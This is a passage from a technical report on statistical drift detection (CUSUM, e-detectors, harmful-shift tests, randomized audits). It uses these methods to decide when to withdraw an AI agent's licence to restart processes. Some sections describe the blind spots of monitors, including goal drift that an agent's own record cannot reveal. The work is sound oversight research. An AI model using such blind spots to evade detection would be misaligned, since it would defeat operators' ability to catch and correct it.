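| 0.5 | 155.2 | 40.4 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

After a rise of one standard deviation, the band takes about 44 hours to raise an alarm, and the agent carries out some 880 restarts in that time. The CUSUM takes 10.4 hours, or some 210 restarts, and has fewer false alarms. If bad restarts cause the whole rise, the agent makes two more of them an hour than before. That adds about 88 bad restarts before the alarm with the band and 21 with the CUSUM.

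The band detects a rise faster only when the rise is about three standard deviations or more, and then by less than an hour. An operator can run both rules, but their false alarm rates nearly add, and together they could produce one false alarm every 206 hours. If the operator widens the band to 3.5 standard deviations, it produces one false alarm in about 2,150 hours, and the two rules together produce one in about 380 hours.

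With the head start in the last column, the sum begins at *h*/2 instead of zero. This shortens the delay only for a change already present when monitoring begins, so it suits the first hours after someone reinstates a license, when the original fault may still be there.

Siegmund's approximation, which Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, explains with worked examples, allows a check by hand. For a one-sided CUSUM, the mean run is

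(e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

where *b* = *h* + 1.166 and Δ is the mean residual minus *k*. In the example *b* is 6.166. Without a change, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives 938 hours. Two such sums, one for rises and one for falls, raise false alarms twice as often, so the two-sided ARL is about 469. After a rise of one standard deviation, Δ is +0.5 and the result is 10.3 hours. Both are within 1% of the exact values.

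A single run can give a misleading impression of the detection delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate the CUSUM with a rise of only 0.1 standard deviations, which the rule detects after 60 readings. Siegmund's approximation gives a mean delay of about 250 readings for the same settings, so detection in their example happened to be much faster than average.

### The shortest possible delay

How much a rule can learn from each reading depends on how different the two distributions are. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures this difference:

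*D*(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(*x*) ln( f₁(*x*)/f₀(*x*) ) d*x*

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the readings come from f₁, or the average evidence that one reading adds after the change. It is zero only if the distributions before and after the change are the same. For a normal distribution whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, it is δ²/2, so a rise of one standard deviation gives 0.5.

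Lorden proved in 1971 that as false alarms become rarer, the best possible worst-case delay grows like

ln(ARL) / *D*(f₁‖f₀)

and that the CUSUM achieves this. Later authors showed that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every ARL, provided that f₀ and f₁ are known.

For an ARL of 465 and a divergence of 0.5, the formula gives 12.3 hours, which is longer than the CUSUM's actual 10.4. There is no contradiction, because the formula contains only the term that dominates when the ARL is very large. Siegmund's approximation supplies the rest. With *k* = 0.5, the two-sided ARL is close to e^*b* and the delay is close to 2*b* − 2, so

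delay ≈ 2 ln(ARL) − 2

The factor of 2 is 1/*D*, as Lorden's result requires, and the constant takes two hours off.

The CUSUM's detection delay grows with the logarithm of its ARL, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Raising the ARL tenfold, from 19 days to more than six months, adds only 4.6 hours, or about 92 restarts. To make false alarms ten times rarer with the band, the operator would have to widen it to about 3.64 standard deviations, which would increase the delay from 44 hours to about 240.

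Small changes remain slow to detect under any rule, because the divergence depends on the square of the rise. For a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation, JMP, another maker of statistical software, gives a mean delay of 281 readings with a Shewhart rule and 139 with the same CUSUM. In the restart example, that rise is an extra 0.5 bad restarts per hour. If the agent had been at its limit of 2%, it would now be at 4.5% and would carry out about 2,800 restarts before the CUSUM raised an alarm.

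Choosing a better metric can help more than choosing a better rule. In the case where the share of bad restarts rises from 2% to 10%, the share of failed requests moves by 0.8 standard deviations, which adds 0.32 units of evidence an hour. Recording whether each restart was good or bad instead adds 0.1 ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.9 ln(0.90/0.98) = 0.084 units per restart, or about 1.7 an hour. This cuts the leading term of the delay to about a fifth. The advantage disappears if it takes a day to establish whether a restart was good.

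### Correlated readings and estimated baselines

These figures assume that the residuals are independent and that the operator knows their true mean and standard deviation. Neither assumption is likely to hold. If a million requests an hour each failed independently with a probability of 1%, the standard deviation of the hourly share of failures would be 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the 0.10 points in the example. Most of the variation must have other causes, such as a busy customer or a slow database, and these often last more than an hour.

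Correlation is particularly harmful to rules that add readings up. Suppose the metric updates only every two hours while the monitor reads it every hour. The CUSUM then counts each deviation twice, which has the same effect as halving the threshold and reading every two hours. By Siegmund's formula, the ARL falls from 465 hours to about 69. The band is affected much less, because its false alarms come in pairs, with about 740 hours between pairs.

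If neighboring residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the software can remove the correlation by including half of the previous residual in each forecast. But the forecast then absorbs half of any lasting rise. A rise of one standard deviation leaves forecast errors with a mean of only 0.58 of their own standard deviation, and the divergence falls to a third of its former value. Even a CUSUM designed for this smaller signal needs about 25 hours to detect the rise at the same ARL, compared with 10.4 for independent readings. Detection is inherently slower because correlated readings contain less new information.

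Estimating the baseline from limited data can also make false alarms more frequent. In factories, engineers often estimate the standard deviation from 25 samples of four or five items. In 10,000 simulations, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* found that this estimate was too low half the time and below 90% of the true value one time in ten. An estimate at 90% of the true value reduces the average number of readings before a false alarm (the ARL) from 370 to 144 for the band and from 465 to about 195 for the CUSUM.

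The operator can widen the limits to compensate. For a baseline of 100 readings, the chapter uses Gandy and Kvaløy's resampling method to raise the EWMA's multiplier *L* from 2.938 to 3.384, which keeps the ARL at 465 or more in 90% of cases. According to the chapter, this lengthens the detection delay only slightly. In its simulated example, the alarm came on the ninth reading after a rise of one standard deviation.

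That one series is weak support. The estimated mean and standard deviation both happened to be too low, so the upper limit settled at 54.6, below the new mean of 55. With the true values, the limit would have been 55.6, above the new mean, and the alarm would probably have taken longer.

A frozen four-week baseline has 672 hourly readings. If they were independent, the typical error in the standard deviation would be under 3%, and the widening could be much smaller. If the readings are correlated, the baseline is equivalent to fewer than 672 independent readings.

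### Guarantees without a full model

The CUSUM's optimality depends on knowing f₀ and f₁. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) gives a method that guarantees the ARL under much weaker assumptions. It uses *e-processes*, which can be understood as bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A bettor starts with one dollar. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the expected fortune is at most one dollar whenever the bettor stops. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the claim.

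Because the time of the change is unknown, the method starts a new one-dollar bet at every reading and adds up the fortunes. If nothing has changed, the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of readings by then. A process with this property is an *e-detector*. The method raises an alarm when the total reaches *A*, and its ARL is at least *A* by the same argument as for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

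For restarts, the claim could be that each one has a probability of at most 2% of making matters worse, given everything that has happened before. A suitable bet multiplies the fortune by 5 after a bad restart and by 0.918 after a good one. At a probability of 2% the average multiplier is 1, and below 2% it is less than 1. After each restart, the software computes

*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁) × 5 if the restart was bad, or (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁) × 0.918 if it was good

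During a long series of good restarts, *M* settles at about 11. If the alarm threshold is 10,000, five bad restarts in a row would then trigger the alarm, taking *M* to 61, 311, 1,561, 7,809 and about 39,000.

The mean time between false alarms is at least 10,000 restarts, or 500 hours, even if the true probability varies with traffic and depends on earlier outcomes, so long as it stays at or below 2%. If the probability rises to 10%, the detection delay is about 110 restarts, or five and a half hours, by Lorden's formula. The rule also tests the agreed limit on harm directly. The next section describes experiments with tests of a model's risk built in this way.

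Shin and colleagues applied their method to the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average before the change was −1 or worse. With the ARL set to at least 1,000 games, the rule detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The result shows that the method can work without a model of the scores, but it doesn't establish a typical delay because it comes from replaying one series in which the researchers knew that an improvement had occurred.

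In the restart example, the operator had to state in advance what counts as unchanged. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement. For every possible constant mean, its method runs an e-detector against the claim that the readings have had that mean from the beginning. The method raises an alarm only when all of these e-detectors have reached *A*, so that no constant mean remains plausible. If nothing has changed, one of these means is the true one, and the method cannot raise an alarm until the e-detector for that mean reaches *A*. That e-detector's false-alarm guarantee therefore applies to the whole method.

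Saha and Ramdas simulated normal readings whose mean rose after the 500th. They set *A* = 1,000 and did 4,000 runs for each size of rise. They compared the results with those of an earlier method that repeatedly computes confidence intervals for the mean. Delays are measured in readings.

| Rise (standard deviations) | Lorden's formula | Non-partitioned e-detector | Repeated confidence intervals |
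|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.25 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

A CUSUM with an ARL of 1,000 that is given both means would detect the rise of one standard deviation in about 11.8 readings. Knowing neither mean therefore delays detection by five or six hours in the restart example. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the e-detector, because its actual ARL may be well above the guaranteed 1,000. On the other hand, the simulated readings were independent, and the e-detector used their true standard deviation.

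The method needs no stated baseline, but this is a mixed benefit for a license because the method responds to any lasting change in the mean, harmful or not. A rule that tests the 2% limit responds only to evidence that restarts have become too dangerous.

The method can also limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. To do this, it gives each starting time a smaller stake than the one before, so that all the stakes together never exceed one dollar. If the rule raises an alarm when the total reaches 20 dollars, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%. A late change takes longer to detect because it starts from a tiny stake. For a rise of one standard deviation, the leading terms of the delay come to about 34 hours after one year of monitoring and 38 hours after five.

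A long ARL may be a solution with a shorter delay. Saha and Ramdas show that with an alarm threshold of *A*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* readings is at most *m*/*A*. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance over five years, or 43,800 hourly readings, can set *A* to 876,000. By Lorden's formula, the delay is then about 27 hours throughout. After five years the bound rises above 5%, but someone will probably have reviewed the license by then.

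A rule with no stated baseline also needs some normal readings before the change. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on detection for rules whose probability of false alarm is at most α. If α is 0.1% and the mean rises by one standard deviation after only five readings, no such rule can have more than a 46% chance of ever detecting the rise. A monitor would have this problem if the agent received its license just before conditions changed, because most of the monitor's readings would come from the changed conditions.

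E-detectors can handle some kinds of correlation too. Saha and Ramdas construct one for binary sequences in which the probability of each outcome depends on the previous one. Suppose 2% of restarts are bad regardless of what came before, then a fault raises the chance of a bad restart to 50% when the previous one was bad. The overall share of bad restarts rises only to 3.8%. At an ARL of 1,000 restarts, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 1,000 restarts for a rule that uses only this share, and about 140 for a rule that also uses the order of the outcomes.

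### Many metrics at once

Operators rarely watch only one metric. If 100 independent metrics each have a three-deviation band, the chance of no false alarms in a given hour is 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or 76%, so about one hour in 4.2 has at least one false alarm. With 100 CUSUMs, about one hour in five does.

The two-sided CUSUM is the smallest case of the same problem. SAS, whose software calculates run lengths, uses the rule that the false alarm rates of the upper and lower sums add:

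1/ARL = 1/ARL₊ + 1/ARL₋

For 100 metrics, the operator can give each one an ARL 100 times as long as the whole system needs. Bands would have to widen to 4.2 standard deviations, and would then take about two months to detect a rise of one standard deviation in a single metric. The CUSUM threshold would have to rise from 5 to about 9.6, but the delay would grow only from 10.4 to 19.5 hours. In Lorden's formula, delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so a hundredfold increase in the ARL adds 2 ln(100) = 9.2 hours.

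The operator needs the correction if all 100 metrics protect one license and any alarm demotes it, because their false alarms add up. If each metric protects a different license, the correction is unnecessary, because each license still has one false alarm in 465 hours, as it would with a single metric. The engineers handle 100 times as many false alarms, but also 100 times as many real ones, so the share of alarms that are real stays the same.

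That share may be unacceptable even for one metric. If a real change occurs once a year on average, a CUSUM with an ARL of 465 hours raises 19 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm has only a 5% chance of being real. As before, demotion is worthwhile only above a probability of *C*/(*C* + *H*), with *C* the loss from a needless demotion and *H* the harm that a justified one prevents. If every real change makes the action unsafe, this condition becomes

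ARL > (*C*/*H*) × mean time between real changes

When *C*, the cost of stopping, equals *H*, the average run length (ARL) should exceed a year, and the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation is about 16 hours. When *H* is nine times *C*, an ARL of about 970 hours is enough, and the delay is just under 12 hours. If only some real changes are harmful, the ARL has to be longer, and if most are harmless, no ARL is long enough to justify demotion on the alarm alone. Simulations like those described later in the report can be used to estimate *C*.

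Metrics are seldom independent. One overloaded database can raise response times, failures and restarts together, so false alarms tend to come in groups. Hours with at least one false alarm are therefore less frequent than they would be if the metrics were independent, and limits that assume independence are stricter than they need to be.

An operator can use e-detectors to combine metrics without knowing how the metrics depend on one another. Shin and colleagues point out that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. The operator can therefore average the 100 values and raise an alarm when the average reaches *A*, and the ARL will be at least *A*. This requires each e-detector's guarantee to hold given the past readings of all the metrics, not only those of its own metric.

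If a single metric changes, its e-detector has to reach almost 100*A* on its own, which adds about 9.2 hours of delay, roughly the same as the correction for separate CUSUMs. But if half the metrics rise together by one standard deviation, each of their e-detectors needs to reach only about 2*A*, which adds about an hour and a half. The average is therefore best suited to faults that affect many metrics at once. The engineer can still identify the metrics that caused the alarm by looking at the largest individual e-detector values.

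## Experiments that separate harmful shifts from harmless ones

A drift detector with few false alarms and a short delay can still be a poor guide to whether an action should stay licensed, because the changes it detects may not make the action unsafe. If most drift is harmless, withdrawing permission at every alarm mainly blocks safe actions. An action can also become dangerous while the monitored metric stays the same.

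*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example of a harmless shift. A model sorts cases into two classes, and one class's share falls from 70% to 30%. A good test for changes in the data would soon raise an alarm. But the two classes hardly overlap, so the error rate of the best model for the original mix rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

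*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse. A model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age, and a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children. The mix of patient ages stays the same, so a monitor of ages raises no alarm, but the model now underestimates the risk to children. Restarts would have the same problem if a database upgrade made them lose data while load and response times stayed the same. Both examples are *concept shifts*, which are changes in how outcomes depend on the inputs. A change in the inputs alone is a *covariate shift*.

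### Testing the risk instead of the data

Podkopaev and Ramdas test the *risk*, which is the expected loss per action, such as the probability that a restart makes matters worse. The loss must have a known maximum. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance, the largest rise in risk that the operator will accept.
2. From labeled cases collected before deployment, calculate an upper bound on the original risk.
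3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound on the average risk since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose engineers checked 1,000 restarts before granting the license and found ten bad ones. The measured rate is 1%, and a standard upper bound on the true rate, with a 2.5% chance of error, is 1.8%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the rate in production passes 2.8%. If the risk has risen by no more than the tolerance, the alarm can sound only if one of the bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee assumes that outcomes are independent, but it holds even if their distribution keeps changing. An operator who already has an absolute limit, such as 2% of restarts, can compare the lower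 bound directly with that limit.

The lower bound must stay valid however often the software recalculates it, and ordinary confidence bounds do not. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with random readings that were 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. They used an ordinary bound with a 10% chance of error. When they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they recalculated it as readings arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. For a bound built from bets, like the e-detectors in the previous section, that share stayed within 10% either way.

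Podkopaev and Ramdas's main simulation used two classes that overlap heavily. The model was the best possible one for a population with 25% of cases in class 1, where its error rate was 12.7%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a shift becomes harmful when class 1 exceeds about 44% of cases. They tried 20 class 1 shares between 10% and 90%, drew at most 2,000 readings for each in batches of 50, and repeated this 250 times. The more a shift raised the error rate, the more often the test raised an alarm and the fewer readings it needed.

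However, the test is unreliable just above the tolerance. With 1,000 labeled cases from before deployment, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. The test therefore can't be expected to raise an alarm until the error rate passes about 20%, which it does when class 1's share reaches 53%. Shifts that bring the share to between 44% and 53% are harmful, but the test would usually miss them even with unlimited production data. Four times as many labeled cases before deployment would roughly halve this gap.

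Podkopaev and Ramdas also introduced shifts into real images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones, and tested whether its error rate rose by ten points. Over 50 runs for each distortion, only moving the digits to a different position in the image was consistently harmful, although this change looks the mildest to a person. Clean digits did not appear to raise the error rate.

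In another experiment, a model that labels photographs gave a set of possible labels instead of one, and the loss was the chance that the set missed the right label. With a target of 10% and a tolerance of five percentage points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. Lowering the target to 5% made the sets larger, and fog was then less harmful. The same shift can be harmful to one action and harmless to another, so an alarm should be specific to the license it protects.

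The average in the third step responds slowly when a monitor has been running for a long time. In a simulation of gradual drift, the share of class 1 started at 25% and rose by ten percentage points after every 200 readings. The test detected the drift consistently. The current error rate passed the limit at about reading 400, but the average since deployment didn't pass it until about reading 950, when the current rate was 23%. The delay could be much longer for restarts. If 1% of restarts are bad for a year and the rate then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 21,900 restarts, or more than six weeks, to reach 2%.

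Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every reading and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length (ARL) of the whole procedure is at least 1/δ. This limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

### Predicted errors in place of labels

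These tests need outcomes, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing outcomes with an *error estimator*, a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error from the inputs alone.

Error estimators are usually inaccurate. In the main experiments, they explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. But an estimator that misjudges the size of errors may still rank most cases correctly, so Amoukou and colleagues count how many cases it flags as high-error instead of averaging its predictions. This requires calibration on labeled cases that were not used to train the estimator or the model it monitors. The software searches for a pair of thresholds, one that defines a large true error and one above which an estimated error is flagged. Among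 the pairs for which fewer than 20% of flags are wrong, it chooses the one that catches the largest share of truly large errors.

Suppose that at calibration the estimator correctly flags 8.5% of all cases as having large errors and wrongly flags another 1.5%. In service, the total share flagged rises from 10% to 16%. The software subtracts the 1.5% to get a lower bound of 14.5% on the share of cases that now have large errors, before allowing for sampling error. It raises an alarm if this bound exceeds the original 8.5% by a large enough margin.

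The inference is sound only if mistaken flags have not become more common. If all six added points were mistakes, the alarm would be false. In the experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, this assumption held about half the time. In the other cases, mistaken flags rose slightly, often by less than one percentage point. They could check this because they had the true labels, which an operator who needs this method would not have.

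Amoukou and colleagues created shifts by removing part of the population from the training data and gradually reintroducing it in production. They used four public datasets, on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. Their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied directly to the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

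The two figures for false alarms are not fully comparable, because each method had its own definition of harm. A shift counted as harmful if that method's own test raised an alarm when given the true labels. Of 7,273 planted shifts, 2,971 were harmful by the new method's definition and 1,218 by the other's. If both methods had raised alarms at random, 59% of the new method's alarms would have been false, compared with 83% of the other's. Part of the new method's advantage therefore comes from the scoring.

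Amoukou and colleagues also tested their method on natural shifts in US census data. They trained a model on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, detection came 427 readings after the change. Any rise in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

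Whether such a cautious detector is preferable depends on how much harm missed harmful shifts and false alarms would each cause. Detectron, an earlier method, trains a new model to agree with the deployed one on old data while disagreeing with it on new data. The more easily the new model can do both, the stronger the evidence of a harmful shift. On the health dataset, with all 8,593 new cases available, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The error estimator detected 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false.

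If a needless demotion does as much harm as a justified one prevents, an alarm justifies demotion only when it is more likely true than false, and only the error estimator's alarms meet that standard. If a justified demotion prevents nine times as much harm as a needless one does, alarms from either method justify demotion, and Detectron misses far fewer harmful shifts. If harmful shifts are rarer in service than in the experiment, a larger share of both methods' alarms will be false.

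No method of this kind can detect the new microbe, because the error estimator uses only the inputs and flags as many cases as before if they have not changed. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) points out that a shift only in how outcomes depend on inputs cannot be identified without labels. An alarm from predicted errors can justify a closer look at the action, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the action is still safe.

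### Reweighting past cases

Prinster and colleagues use true outcomes to test whether outcomes still depend on inputs as they did before, not whether the risk has risen. Their method extends the *conformal test martingale*, a series of bets that the data have changed. For each new case, the software calculates a *p*-value, the share of cases so far with a larger error, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A bettor who starts with one dollar and expects small values can multiply their money by 1.5 − *p* each time, gaining 40% if *p* is 0.1 and losing 40% if it is 0.9. Without a change, the chance that the bettor ever reaches 100 dollars is at most 1%.

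Ordinary martingales do not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the error rate rose slowly from 9% to 18%, and in another it rose from 19% to 29%. The original rate was 12.7% and they tolerated an increase of five points, so they classed only the second drift as harmful. The martingales' values still behaved similarly in both, because the method compares cases with one another and not with an agreed limit. When the shift happened before the first reading, the martingales could not detect it.

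A *weighted* martingale reweights the old cases to match the new mix of inputs. Suppose 20% of past restarts happened at peak load and 60% do now. Each past peak-load restart then gets a weight of 3, and every other past restart gets a weight of 0.5. If only the mix has changed, the weighted *p*-values are spread evenly, and the martingale's value is not expected to grow. The value tends to grow if restarts at the same load now turn out differently, or if the new inputs are too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work.

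A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, determines when reweighting begins. It also helps explain alarms from the main martingale. If the second martingale has detected no change in the inputs, a concept shift is the likely cause of the alarm. If it has detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to correct.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a survey of medical spending, introducing a shift in the inputs after the 500th of 3,000 readings. At least 90% of outcomes still fell within the model's prediction intervals, as intended. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale crossed its alarm threshold, but the weighted one did not. In a test on photographs, run only five times, they increased the brightness and the share of altered images in stages. The weighted martingale did not respond to the mildest change, responded to the next without raising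 an alarm, and raised one at the most severe.

They then introduced concept shifts into three datasets and compared detection delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests, using a tolerance of zero. The figures below are mean delays over 200 runs, measured in number of readings, using reweighted prediction intervals.

| Dataset | 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm: weighted martingale | 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm: risk test | ARL of 20,000: weighted martingale | ARL of 20,000: risk test |
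|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

The weighted martingale is three to five times as fast when the operator limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the operator controls the average run length (ARL) instead, its advantage is small for medical spending and disappears for bike sharing. The running average in the simpler risk test may explain much of that test's delay. The version with an ARL guarantee avoids this by starting new tests, but its computing time grows with the square of the number of readings.

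The weighted martingale is fast, but it has no tolerance, so it can eventually raise an alarm for a concept shift too small to matter. Prinster and colleagues let it bet on large *p*-values as well as small ones, so it can even respond when errors become smaller. It tests for changes in how an action works, but someone still has to measure whether the risk exceeds the limit.

Prinster and colleagues also corrected their central theorem. Early versions left out the condition that each new case may depend on the earlier cases but not on their order, and a counterexample with three observations disproved the original statement. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments. For restarts, the condition could fail during an outage, when the next crash depends on what has just happened.

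### Permitted changes

An operator may also want to specify in advance which changes the detector should ignore. Cobb and Van Looveren list this as one of three practical requirements that research tends to overlook. The others are a known rate of false alarms when nothing has changed and software that learns which features of the data to compare.

Many detectors have no known false alarm rate because they repeat an ordinary test on a sliding window of recent data. Consecutive tests share almost all their readings, so their results are highly correlated. Some designers use a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, but in Cobb and Van Looveren's experiments the true rate was orders of magnitude below that limit. The operator therefore unknowingly accepts a longer detection delay than necessary.

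Learned comparisons are useful for images and text, where nobody can list in advance every feature that might change. The software can train a classifier to tell old data from recent data, then test it on examples not used in training. If the classifier does better than chance, the data have changed. In 2022, Cobb and Van Looveren knew of no work that had adapted this method to continuous monitoring.

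One example of a permitted change is a shift in patients' ages for a model that identifies skin lesions. Ages vary through the day, and the model has trained on all of them, so a morning with many older patients should not raise an alarm, but a broken camera should. The operator can name age as a *context variable*, and the detector then looks only for differences that a change in age does not explain.

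However, a shift toward familiar conditions can still make an action unsafe. Suppose 1% of restarts are bad at ordinary load and 5% at peak load. If the share of restarts at peak load rises from 20% to 60%, the overall share of bad restarts rises from 1.8% to 3.4%, past the 2% limit. A detector that treats load as context raises no alarm, because restarts at each load are as safe as before. A weighted martingale would adjust for the change in the same way. This works for a forecaster, which can widen its prediction intervals when cases become harder, but a restart has no equivalent adjustment. The operator should therefore permit a change in load only if restarts remain safe at any mix of loads, or set a separate limit for peak hours.

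### When the action changes its own evidence

Even a test with true outcomes can mislead if the action has changed those outcomes. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and may arrange a follow-up appointment, which can prevent the return.

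Suppose the model marks 100 patients as high-risk, and 60 of them would return without extra care. Clinicians arrange follow-ups for 80 of the 100, which halves those patients' risk. Then 36 patients return, 24 of the 80 and 12 of the other 20. The share of correct warnings appears to fall from 60% to 36%, although the model is as accurate as before and the appointments prevented 24 returns. This apparent drop grows as clinicians trust the model more. Feng and colleagues add that predictions of low risk can look better than they are, so a monitor may also miss a real decline.

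Restarts have a similar problem. If an agent restarts every process that seems about to deadlock, and each is healthy ten minutes later, the record does not show how many would have recovered without help. So the share of successful restarts could stay at 99% even if the agent's judgment about when to restart became worthless.

Feng and colleagues therefore define performance causally, as how often a prediction would be right if every patient received a given treatment. They compare three standards. An operator can require good average performance, good performance in each of several named groups, or predictions that are not overconfident for any kind of patient. Average performance is the easiest to interpret, but it can hide a decline in one group. The third standard, the strictest, can detect a decline sooner, but an alarm may come from a very small group or from a fault that existed from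 the start. In simulations, they tested each standard with data from ordinary care and with data from patients randomly assigned to treatments, and the six resulting procedures behaved differently.

Random assignment removes the bias because the prediction no longer affects who receives treatment. A *hold-out set* applies the same idea to a deployed model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes a design in which software hides risk scores from physicians for a random sample of patients, who can still receive the same treatments as everyone else. The difference in outcomes between the groups measures the effect of the scores. Developers retrain the model only on the hold-out set, where the scores have not influenced care.

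However, patients in the hold-out set miss any benefit of the scores. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that hold-out sets are difficult to implement for models of hospital returns and deaths, and describes methods that work with ordinary data instead. One of these, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, aims to identify whether the model or something external caused a drift. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more limited experiment. Each time a set number of cases has passed, the operator uses a fixed number of cases to test whether predictions are changing outcomes. This limits how many cases are used for testing, but a change just after one test can go unnoticed until the next.

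For restarts, a hold-out could be a short delay. The agent would leave a random 2% of suspect processes (about 67 a week) alone for a minute and record how many recovered. Engineers should exclude processes whose failure would do serious harm in that minute, so the results would apply only to the rest.

In a *randomized audit*, engineers check a random sample of the restarts that the agent carried out to find how many made matters worse. The sample must be random because engineers who choose what to check tend to pick suspicious cases, which makes the measured rate of harm too high.

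Auditing a sample of restarts takes less work than checking them all, but it delays detection. In the previous section, the rule for the 2% limit needed about 110 outcomes, or five and a half hours, to detect a rise to 10%, with at least 500 hours between false alarms on average. If engineers audit only 5% of restarts, they get one outcome an hour. They can then lower the threshold and still keep the same 500 hours between false alarms, so the rule needs only about 74 outcomes. But collecting those takes 74 hours, and in that time the agent makes about 148 bad restarts instead of 11. The audit is unbiased however much the agent influences the ordinary metrics, but on its own it is too slow for an action that can do serious damage within a day.

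Delayed outcomes cause a further difficulty, since a later section describes a proof that delayed labels alone cannot establish the current risk.

### Two runs with the same record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most general argument for outside checks in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They use "drift" to mean that an AI system's goal has departed from the one its principal (the responsible person or institution) set, which differs from the term's meaning in the rest of this subject. They argue that the system's own record cannot always establish whether such drift has occurred.

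The paper's example is a coding agent that has to update one service, which it reaches through an alias. Another system translates the alias into an address. In one run the alias leads to the right service, and in the other it leads to a different one. The agent's instructions, its actions and every response it receives are identical in both runs. A monitor that reads only this record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help.

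The proof is valid but short, and its importance depends on whether such pairs of runs can occur in a given deployment. Li and colleagues accept that this has to be established case by case. If the deployment system returns an authenticated identifier for the service it changed, the two records differ and the problem disappears. In the database experiments by Weber and Taneja described earlier, the traces omitted the values that programs passed to their tools, so a fuller record would have distinguished some right actions from wrong ones.

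The argument also concerns a monitor that is never wrong about any permitted run, which is a stricter standard than a license needs. If the alias leads to the wrong service once in 10,000 runs, a monitor that always approves is right 99.99% of the time. That may be good enough for a reversible update but unacceptable for deleting a database. Li and colleagues agree that statistical monitoring can still be useful, but point out that it needs reference labels to connect its signals to the outcomes that matter.

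A randomized audit can supply those labels. If 1% of updates reach the wrong service, an engineer who picks 300 at random and checks which service each one actually changed has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The audit tests the error rate of the whole class of updates, but any unchecked update could still be wrong, so the software should confirm that it has the right service before making an irreversible update.

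Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart outside checks can be in a long run. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being correct when the earlier ones were, 13 steps in a row have at least a 51% chance of being free of error. An operator who wants at least 90% can allow only two steps between checks. The 95% figure describes past performance. If conditions change and it falls to 90%, two steps have only an 81% chance of being free of error, and the operator needs fresh outcomes to detect the fall.

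## Simulated rules for withdrawing and restoring permission

A reliable alarm does not determine how much permission to withdraw, for how long, or what should restore it. Several researchers published rules for this in 2026 but tested only parts of them, mostly on synthetic data. For many of the rules, simple probability calculations show how they would behave when applied to restarts.

### Three states

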